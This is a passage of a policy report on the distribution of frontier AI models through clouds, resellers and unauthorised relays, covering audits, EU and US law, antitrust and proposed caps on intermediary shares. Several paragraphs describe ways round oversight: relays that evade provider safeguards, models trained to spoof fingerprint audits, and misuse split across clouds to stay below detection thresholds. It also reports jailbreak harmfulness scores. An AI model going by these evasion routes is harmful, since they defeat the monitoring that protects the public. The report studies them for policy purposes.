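Fingerprinting is a way to try to identify a model by comparing its answers with those of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on unauthorised sellers. The study began with software that researchers had published alongside papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through a programming interface, 21 used such a seller. A wider search found 17 sellers in the code of 187 papers. Individuals without a transparent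 identity ran 15 of the 17 sellers.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular sellers, 24 combinations in all. Eleven failed fingerprinting:

- Four matched a small open model from a different company. Two sellers' "GPT-5", for instance, resembled GLM-4-9B, which has nine billion parameters.
- Three matched another DeepSeek model, in two cases one without the reasoning ability the buyer had asked for.
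- Four matched a newer or larger model from the right company.

The last group is odd because a seller has little reason to supply more than the buyer ordered. Some of these cases may be mistakes by the fingerprinting method. In a trial where the researchers knew the right answers, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest sellers, a rate that would produce less than one error in 24 combinations. But the trial covered only three models, and closely related models may be harder to tell apart.

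A service could pass the fingerprint test and still perform worse than the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three sellers, but it answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had reduced the model's reasoning effort to save money. The Dutch claims handler would see the right model's name on her screen and have no easy way to notice the difference.

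Responses through the sellers were sometimes less harmful and sometimes more harmful than those from the official provider. Under one kind of jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the sellers. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.01 through OpenAI and 0.05 through one seller. A researcher who tested a model's safeguards through these sellers could therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's danger.

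Unlike that study, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude. It audited ten commercial services that each sell several companies' models. The researchers anonymised the services and trained software to recognise each model from its answers to 55 questions. The table shows how often the software recognised the answers as coming from the model the service claimed to sell.

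| Model | Official service | Best seller | Worst seller | Sellers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 95% | 47% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 97% | 13% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 96% | 55% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 97% | 58% | 6 |

A seller could serve one model faithfully but not another, so a buyer can't verify a seller by testing a single model. One seller scored 94% on GPT-5 but 58% on Claude. Another scored well on both GPT-5 and Gemini but charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

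A score of 58% may mean that the seller replaced only some of the answers. If the software recognises 97% of genuine answers and never mistakes a substitute for Claude, a seller would score about 58% by sending 60% of requests to Claude and the rest elsewhere. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this mixing dilution and proposes a way to estimate how many test requests an audit needs to detect it. If a seller replaces 5% of answers at random, an audit with a perfect detector has a 36% chance of missing it with 20 requests (0.95²⁰), but less than a 1% chance with 100. The seller can also change its behaviour after the audit, and researchers have shown that a weak model can be trained to imitate another model's fingerprint.

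Relays that deliver the real model are probably a bigger worry for a provider's safety team than those that substitute a weaker one. Someone who hopes to misuse GPT-5 but gets a nine-billion-parameter model avoids OpenAI's safeguards but also loses most of GPT-5's ability to help. The substitution also leaves ordinary buyers worse off, and OpenAI may get the blame for the bad answers.

### Countermeasures

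Since April 2026, Anthropic has required some users to pass an identity check with a government ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that sellers use forged documents or recruit people in poorer countries to pass the check for them. The check still raises the cost of each account, but a relay can divide that cost among its customers. If passing the check costs $30 and forty customers share the account, each pays 75 cents more. The check also identifies only the person who opened the account, not the people who use it afterwards.

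Providers can also look for links between accounts. Anthropic shares technical clues with other AI companies, cloud companies and authorities, and Team Cymru gave the affected providers the addresses of the relays it found. Such clues can be crude. A time zone, for example, covers a great many legitimate customers. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones and later said it would remove the system because it had other methods.

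The three agencies want providers, clouds and routers to share more information, because each sees only part of a campaign. SecureWorld points out that competing companies have no established way of doing this, and that the agencies didn't say who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

The agencies also recommend that providers secretly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of copying. This could spoil the training data without alerting the copier, but it would hurt any legitimate heavy user whom the provider suspected by mistake. It would also confuse audits. If a relay's answers differ from the official model's, the relay may have swapped the model, or the provider may have recognised the relay and degraded its service. (Zhang and colleagues finished their tests in December 2025, well before the agencies gave this advice.)

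Audits are most useful to buyers who want the genuine model. Websites now offer to test sellers, and some sellers use badges to claim that their models have passed verification, but buyers have no obvious way to check the badges. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers offer an official test.

A public list of approved resellers would be simpler. The Dutch insurer's purchasing department could quickly look up a seller, and the provider could require customer records and regular audits before listing a reseller. Anthropic's terms already require its approval for resale, but there is little public evidence on how well such lists work for AI models. A list wouldn't stop buyers who use a relay because Anthropic won't sell to them.

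These measures mainly aim to detect resale. Just Security argues that companies' technical defences haven't changed the incentives and calls for government action. That seems right for the copying campaigns, since a laboratory that can save years of research will pay for new accounts, though a student who wants cheap help with homework may give up sooner.

### Leaks through the large clouds

The relay market seems to be a good argument for having a few large sellers. Team Cymru found its first 10,867 relays on 457 hosting networks. No network hosted more than about 11% of them, so the HHI across networks can't be much above 1,000. Shutting down the largest network would leave almost nine-tenths of the relays running.

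The relays' software is far more concentrated. About 87% ran one free program and 12% ran its predecessor, by the same developer, which gives an HHI of about 7,700. A provider that learned to recognise traffic from those two programs might find most relays at once. But people have made more than 8,000 copies of the newer program's code, and anyone with a copy could alter it. These figures may also be too high if the researchers found relays by looking for these programs.

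Large clouds don't keep relays out, however. Anthropic says the fraudulent accounts sent traffic through third-party clouds as well as its own service. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, citing Korean and American reporting, says resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or AWS. That evidence is second-hand, and nobody has published a count of fraudulent accounts by channel. But it fits how relays work, because a relay that sells the real Claude has to get it from a company that runs the model.

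On the routes described so far, only Anthropic, AWS and Google run Claude. Any request that a relay actually sends to Claude ends up on one of these companies' machines, so adding relays doesn't change who could detect misuse. Splitting the logs among more operators can make misuse harder to detect. Suppose each operator investigates when 300 accounts ask for the same narrow thing on the same day. A network with 600 accounts at Anthropic would trigger an investigation, but one with 200 accounts at each of the three companies would not unless they combined their data, and AWS doesn't share Bedrock prompts with Anthropic.

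The case for a few large sellers is therefore strongest when those sellers also run the model and keep the logs. Even then, selling through three large companies doesn't guarantee uniform treatment, since they store and review Fable traffic differently.

The evidence against small sellers is also weaker than it looks. Relays exist to get around the provider's rules, so their conduct is weak evidence of how fifty small resellers would behave under contracts they could lose. In the audit by Lin and colleagues, some services matched the official model almost exactly, while others selling the same model failed badly. The audit doesn't record which services had the providers' permission, so it can't show whether the failures came from small size or lack of accountability.

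## What law asks of providers and intermediaries

A relay that sells access through stolen accounts is already breaking the law. It is less clear what the law requires of AWS, Microsoft or an approved reseller, because most safety duties apply to companies that make models or build on them, and few apply to companies that only sell access. A separate question is how far competition law lets a provider go in making its distributors, or its rivals, follow the same safety rules.

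### Who answers for a model in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on the company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the European market under its own name. Since August 2025, that company has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

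Whether the developer or the cloud company is the legal seller probably makes little difference here, because Claude and GPT carry their developers' names either way. OpenAI therefore presumably has to assess the systemic risks of models whose Azure traffic it can't see.

Providers must also give the companies that build on their models information about the model, including its usage policy and distribution methods, and keep it current, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If the maker of the Dutch insurer's claims software uses Claude, Anthropic owes it this documentation and remains responsible for the model, while the software company is responsible for the finished product. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says that a provider can avoid the model duties by explicitly excluding the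 European market. If a company puts the model into a product for Europe anyway, that company takes on those duties.

A cloud company that only hosts Claude develops neither the model nor the product, so neither set of duties clearly applies to it. These provisions don't require AWS to search the insurer's prompts for misuse, even when it holds a month of them.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

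A company that trains an existing model further can itself become a provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission checks whether the modification used more than one-third of the computing operations used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

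A rough calculation shows how exceptional it would be to reach the threshold. Suppose the software company trains a model further on a billion tokens of insurance documents. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion active parameters would need 6 × 10²¹ operations. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is a third of that, 10²⁶, which is about 17,000 times what the company would use.

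Cloud customers often won't know how much computing power went into the original model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the threshold is then one-third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations if the original model has systemic risk, and one-third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The software company's project would still be about 550 times too small to cross the higher threshold. A company like Cursor, which built its own model on an open one, has more reason to check whether it crosses a threshold.

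A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. But if the model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The high threshold exempts thousands of ordinary businesses from rules meant for AI developers, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's safeguards still work, because further training can weaken refusals even when it uses very little computing power. A regulator might still treat that as a significant change in systemic risk, but the one-third rule wouldn't flag it.

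### The Code of Practice

Providers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the AI Act. They use its documentation form to list the channels through which customers in Europe can get the model. The Code's safety chapter includes limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. Under the same chapter, providers should make it easy for users and companies further down the chain to report serious incidents.

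These commitments bind the provider that signs the Code. They don't appear to oblige a cloud company to send reports about another company's model. Amazon and Microsoft have both signed, but as developers of their own models. Anthropic has therefore promised to gather information about incidents that AWS is better placed to notice on Bedrock. The promise may at least help Anthropic negotiate with AWS, because Anthropic can say it needs the information to comply with European law.

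### Identity checks in the United States

The closest US equivalent to a safety duty on intermediaries is a proposal that has been pending for almost three years. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records of the checks. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* (2024).

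Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the proposed rule to two executive orders, President Trump's 2021 order on cyberattacks and President Biden's later order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. BIS appears to have neither finalised nor withdrawn the proposal, so cloud companies don't have to comply with it.

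Even a final rule would cover only part of model distribution. The proposal applies to infrastructure, meaning computing power on which customers can run software of their choice, and not to access that only lets a customer send prompts to Claude. It could still hinder relays, some of which run on American servers, because a foreign trader who rented such a server would have to prove his identity.

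BIS has since gone further on computing power itself. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from getting round US chip restrictions by renting the chips in third countries, according to BIS (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works:

- A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will give a restricted customer more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them.
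- A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Access through an intermediary counts.
- The supplier has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that before going ahead.

The duty to check customers thus passes along the chain, like a flow-down term in a contract. But the rule probably doesn't apply to ordinary sales of model access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS didn't define remote access, a term that usually means renting capacity in someone else's data centre. A Chinese-owned company that sends prompts to Claude doesn't control the machines that process them, and it shares those machines with many other customers.

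Companies may also challenge the rule's legal basis. BIS used to advise that its export regulations did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, and it supported a bill that would have expanded its powers. It now says that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

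### State laws and the federal gap

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act likewise places its duties on developers. Neither law appears to make cloud companies or resellers responsible for models that others trained, though both may apply to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for the models they train themselves. The available evidence doesn't show whether Illinois places any duty on intermediaries.

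Congress could change this but hadn't by the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to add more incident reporting and to override only weaker state laws. The roundup doesn't mention duties for companies that distribute models.

### Inquiries into the clouds

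Competition authorities have looked at the same cloud companies, but to find out whether customers and AI developers can switch clouds and whether the largest providers can use their position to hold back rivals. The table shows where three authorities stood in early December 2026.

| Authority | Subject | Main findings | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Partnerships between clouds and AI developers | Possible harm to competition, with no finding that anyone broke the law | Staff report, January 2025 |
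| European Commission | Whether AWS and Azure are "gatekeepers" | Preliminary yes, June 2026 | Final decision pending |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Amazon and Microsoft's cloud businesses | Recommended further investigation, July 2025 | Decided in March 2026 not to pursue it for now |

The FTC's staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud providers had obtained shares in the developers' equity or revenue, and some consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch providers, and could give the providers sensitive information about the developers' technology and business.

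Since that report, Microsoft has lost its exclusivity, and Amazon has invested in OpenAI too. The FTC isn't publicly known to have brought a case over the partnerships. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its ties to cloud providers have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more, Hindustan Times reports.

The European inquiry has gone furthest. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission can designate a large digital service as a gatekeeper and impose special obligations on it. On 18 November 2025, the Commission opened two investigations of AWS and Azure and a third, broader one on the cloud market (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

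Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud service meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can designate a company that falls short of them. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) calls both services an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission found high switching costs and regarded AI tools and partnerships as a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. The finding, though still preliminary, supports the idea that selling Claude and GPT helps the big clouds keep their customers.

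The Commission had planned to decide in November, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). At the end of that month, unnamed sources in a Reuters report still expected designation within weeks (carried by CNA as *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*). The decision was still pending in early December. If designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply.

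Both companies object to the new obligations, Amazon because it says competition in Europe is healthy and Microsoft because it says regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026) gives AWS 30% of the European cloud market and Azure 25%, but those figures cover all cloud computing and are a poor guide to who sells the most model access. Microsoft's complaint has some merit for AI models, since Google sells Claude as well as Gemini and would not be covered by the obligations.

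Designation could affect safety measures even though the Commission isn't pursuing AI safety. The DMA already requires gatekeepers to let customers move their data. If customers could switch more easily, Anthropic would lose less by leaving Bedrock. The DMA also limits how far a gatekeeper may favour its own products, which might make it harder for Amazon to retaliate by steering customers to its own models. It is unclear how far these rules would apply to a catalogue of AI models, and the Commission hasn't published the extra conditions it is preparing for the clouds.

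The British CMA's cloud investigation ended on 31 July 2025 with a recommendation that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", according to its case page, *Cloud services market investigation*. That status would let the CMA set binding rules for how the two companies price and license their services. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that the CMA saw only a limited effect of AI on cloud competition at the time but expected the effect to grow.

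On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board decided not to prioritise those investigations, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026). It instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (2026) reported that these aren't binding and cover the fees customers pay to move data out of a cloud and how well different clouds work together. The CMA also planned to start investigating Microsoft's business software in May, partly because of concerns that its licensing restricts cloud competition, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026). That investigation doesn't cover AWS.

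### Identical terms for every distributor

Competition law also limits what a provider can do about safety. US courts judge most vertical restraints, the rules a supplier sets for its distributors, under the rule of reason, which weighs a rule's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would probably pass this test, because Anthropic appears to have chosen it alone, it didn't set anyone's prices, and customers who disliked it could buy from OpenAI.

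In the EU, applying identical terms to all resellers can help a supplier justify restricting resale. A supplier may limit resale to approved companies if it chooses them by objective standards of quality, applies those standards uniformly and demands no more than the product requires. A public list of approved AI resellers could meet that test. A provider that excused AWS from a rule but enforced it on a small reseller would find the restriction harder to justify.

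The risk grows if distributors start reaching agreements with each other through the provider. If AWS accepted a storage rule on condition that Google did too, and Anthropic passed assurances between them, a court might see an agreement between two competing clouds with Anthropic as the go-between. US courts found in the e-books case that Apple had organised such an arrangement among publishers. No public evidence shows that the clouds accepted Anthropic's rule this way. But all three also develop their own models, so even an ordinary conversation about distribution is between competitors.

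Cutting off a distributor can also create legal risk for a provider. American law gives companies wide freedom to choose their customers, but a provider with great market power has less freedom, especially in Europe. If the provider competes with the distributor it cuts off, as OpenAI does with Cursor's owner, a court may suspect that safety is a pretext.

### Common terms among rivals

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in June 2026 that both would store every prompt for 30 days. No cloud could have used one company's terms to bargain for looser terms from the other, and an attacker couldn't have avoided storage by switching models. But customers would have had no alternative either, and Anthropic would have been under less pressure to soften its rule. Competition law exists partly to preserve that kind of pressure.

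The usual antitrust defence is that the cooperation is narrow, necessary for safety and leaves the companies competing on everything else. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds this defence strongest for sharing technical information about threats. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to cause problems. Under that approach, Anthropic could tell Google how to recognise a hacking group that both might be serving. Agreements on release dates or "deployment conditions" are legally riskier, and a shared storage rule for all distributors looks very much like a deployment condition.

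The defence can fail, as it did in 1978 when the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that it had barred its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the decision may prevent agencies from excusing harm to competition because of safety benefits. AI companies would therefore do better to argue that a common rule improves competition, for example because customers will buy more from an industry they trust.

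The companies disagree about whether they need special protection. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked in September 2026 for a waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need one. Both may be right, since Amodei was asking about limits on output and Lehane was talking about safety cooperation more generally.

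Enforcers are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department is reportedly considering issuing guidance, and it can already review a company's plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue.

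Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits, although judges may find it persuasive. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that a September suit accuses the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that existing laws sheltering joint research only partly protect agreements on the pace of development.

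Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But the Senate hadn't begun debating its version of the bill by early November, according to *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (MeriTalk, 2026), and Congress was still negotiating the bill's contents at the end of the month.

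A 2015 law already protects companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack, including from antitrust claims, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. The Banks–Schiff proposal, as reported, would let providers warn each other about more kinds of threat, such as a customer seeking help with a biological weapon. It wouldn't let them agree on the terms that AWS, Google and Microsoft must accept.

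## Limits on the share one intermediary may hold

No current law limits the share of a provider's sales that one intermediary may handle, and nobody appears to have published a proposal for such a limit. The nearest proposals address the market power of cloud companies in general. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a blueprint for US legislation, includes structural separation, which stops a company from owning businesses that compete with its customers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) discuss the same tool for the AI industry, along with duties to treat customers alike and to make different companies' systems work together. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, includes open distribution channels among its three goals. A bill in the U.S. Senate would require the Defense Department to hold a competition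 for each purchase of cloud services or foundation models.

AWS could probably comply with all of these and still sell half of all access to Claude. The four designs below adapt rules from banking, accounting and competition law, and their percentages are only illustrations. The last design, a ban on exclusive rights with a duty to let customers move, has support from competition campaigners, who have called on governments to cancel unfair exclusive partnerships and make switching easier. The other three appear to have no published advocates for frontier models.

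| Design | What it measures | Level | Who enforces it | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Tokens, by the company that runs the model | 25% of a provider's total | A regulator with power over the provider, under a new law | Divide one channel among companies that look separate |
| Threshold for extra duties | Tokens, with high-risk use as a second test | 10% | An AI regulator that can inspect both provider and intermediary | Stay just below 10% |
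| Disclosure of channel shares | Revenue and tokens | Every intermediary above 5% | The securities regulator for listed companies, an AI regulator for the rest | Write the contract so that the intermediary doesn't count |
| Ban on exclusive rights, with a duty to let customers move | Contract terms and the cost of switching | Every intermediary, whatever its share | Competition authorities | Head starts, discounts and features that work on only one cloud |

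### What to count

A cap based on revenue is the easiest to audit, but a provider can change its revenue shares without moving any customers. Suppose Anthropic's largest cloud carries 27% of its gross sales, and all three clouds charge 35 cents per dollar of sales. If Anthropic rewrote its contracts so that it booked only what it received after those fees, that cloud's share would fall to about 21%. A revenue cap would also miss Azure's sales of OpenAI's models, because Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI anything for them.

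Counting tokens avoids both problems, since the company that runs the model has to count them anyway. But coding agents use so many tokens that a cloud popular with programmers could reach the cap even if there was little dangerous use on it.

High-risk use is the most relevant basis for a safety cap, but it is also the hardest to measure. If Anthropic's systems detect nearly all dangerous requests and AWS's detect half, Bedrock will appear to receive half as many as it does. A cap on detected misuse would therefore reward the cloud provider that checks least carefully. An auditor could reduce this problem by running the same classifier on a random sample of requests from every channel, but AWS would have to agree to let the auditor work inside Bedrock.

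An intermediary's share depends on how the market is defined, which may explain why published figures for the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the ordinary cloud market differ. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, puts it at 63%. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* puts it at two-thirds, and Tyagi (2026), in *Can Europe's Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?*, puts it at more than three-quarters.

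For model developers, the gap is much wider. *Artificial Intelligence* gives an HHI of about 490 for 2025, apparently based on how many frontier models each developer released. Anthropic had 40% of the market by business spending at the end of that year, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to Menlo Ventures figures in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 2,770.

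### A hard cap

A provider can't order its customers to buy elsewhere, so to keep a cloud's share below 25%, it would have to turn away new customers there, ration their tokens or charge them more.

Whether a cloud complies with the cap also depends on sales in other channels. A cloud with 24 of a provider's 100 units of sales complies with a 25% cap. If the provider's direct sales then fall by 10 units, the cloud has 24 of 90, or 26.7%, and breaches the cap even though its own sales haven't changed. If a cloud has 30 of the 100 units and the customers it turns away leave the provider altogether, it has to lose 6.7 units rather than 5 to reach 25%, because the provider's total sales fall too.

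A very low cap may be impossible to meet. Anthropic's largest cloud partner handles at least 16% of its sales, so a 15% cap would force Anthropic to move some sales to its own service or to a fourth cloud. It is unknown whether Anthropic would meet a 25% cap.

Banking has the best-known limit of this kind. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international standard, *Large exposures*, limits a bank's exposure to any one borrower or other counterparty to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. The standard is meant to ensure that a bank survives if its largest borrower suddenly fails. The limit is 15% between the world's most important banks, because the failure of one could spread to the others. The standard took effect in 2019, according to the Financial Stability Institute's *Large exposures standard* (2022).

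The 25% limit on a bank's lending to one borrower is a percentage of the bank's capital, not of its total lending, so it doesn't transfer to shares of sales. A bank with $10 billion of Tier 1 capital and $150 billion of loans may lend one borrower $2.5 billion, which is 1.7% of its loans. The limit is therefore no reason to think that a cloud with 25% of a provider's sales is safe or that one with 30% is dangerous.

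The two risks also differ in who is harmed. A failed loan hurts the bank that made it, while misuse of Claude mostly harms people who have no contract with Anthropic or AWS. A bank that reaches its limit with one borrower can lend the rest of its money to a government, since the standard exempts sovereigns, but a model provider that reaches its limit with one intermediary may end up selling through a reseller that nobody checks.

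The Basel rules against evasion are more useful. A bank must treat two companies as one if the first controls the second, or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other. One sign that it would spread is that one company gets at least half its gross receipts from the other. A distribution cap would need a similar rule, so that if a consultancy bought all its Claude access through AWS, its Claude sales would count towards AWS's share.

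Banks also have to look inside investment funds to see who ultimately owes them money. If a bank can't do this for a fund and the amount is above 0.25% of its capital, it must add that amount to a single "unknown client", according to the law firm Chapman. A provider could likewise cap its total sales to end customers it can't identify. This might discourage sales through opaque resellers, but it wouldn't catch a relay whose accounts look like those of ordinary customers.

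### The diffusion rule's caps

The Biden administration tried caps in AI policy with its diffusion rule of January 2025, which covered advanced chips. It wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep most other countries at least a generation behind in AI. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes two kinds of limit:

- Each country in a large middle group could import computing power equal to about 49,900 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.
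- US companies with a general authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least 75% in the US and its closest allies, and could put no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group.

The 7% limit is the nearest precedent for a share cap, because it restricted how much of one company's total could be located in one place. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed the limit.

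The country limit was fixed in computing power, so it would have allowed fewer chips each year as chips became more powerful. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 H100s have the same computing power as about 13,200 newer GB300 chips. A percentage cap on distribution wouldn't tighten in this way, but its exceptions could matter as much as those to the country limit. A buyer in the middle group could have imported up to 1,699 H100s or their equivalent without a licence, and these didn't count towards the country's limit. Thirty such buyers could together have imported more than the national allowance. Chips for approved companies didn't count either, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

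We can learn little from the rule about whether caps work, because the government abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. The rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department was still calling it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The government formally repealed it only in November 2026, in a rule on remote access to chips that states that the old rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

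The comparison has other weaknesses. Customs officers can count chips, but a relay can resell access to Claude in seconds. The diffusion rule also tried to limit what certain countries could build, whereas a distribution cap would shift use of a model between intermediaries without changing the total. CSIS's warning that countries under a cap might turn to open models probably applies to a distribution cap too. A customer who can't buy Claude through its usual cloud might also switch to an open model, and then no provider or cloud company would monitor its use.

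### Duties above a threshold

A law could impose duties on large clouds instead of limiting their growth. A cloud that carried more than 10% of a provider's tokens might have to pass a yearly audit, install the provider's classifier updates within a fixed time and tell the provider when it bans a customer. It could also have to share logs, though the complaints about Anthropic's retention rule suggest that customers would more readily accept alerts that omit the logged content.

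The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is meant to keep banks and insurers running when their technology suppliers fail, works roughly this way. Financial firms, including the Dutch insurer, keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors collected these registers as the first step in choosing which suppliers to oversee, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities Designate Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA.

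On 18 November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 critical ICT suppliers, which they now oversee directly. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the criteria include the damage a large failure would do, the importance of the firms that depend on the supplier, and how concentrated that reliance is. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds that the authorities considered how easily customers could replace a supplier.

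DORA, however, deals with outages, not with what people do while the service is running. It also measures how much customers depend on a provider, so if every insurer in Europe ran on AWS, AWS would be critical under DORA even if it sold no Claude. The supervisors could start from the registers because they already regulate the firms that keep them, but no authority has a similar list of everyone who buys access to frontier models.

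A 10% threshold would cover at least one of Anthropic's clouds, whatever the split among them. But a percentage alone would miss companies that are large in absolute terms. One per cent of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 was $332 million, and an intermediary with that much business can presumably afford an audit. A second threshold, measured in tokens, would cover such an intermediary. The regulator would also need some discretion. The European Commission considers AWS and Azure gatekeepers, at least provisionally, even though they fall below the numerical thresholds of the Digital Markets Act.

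Intermediaries below the threshold might do less for safety, and an attacker would look for a reseller with 0.1% of sales and no audit. A threshold therefore makes sense only if all intermediaries also have basic duties, such as knowing their customers and closing accounts when the provider asks.

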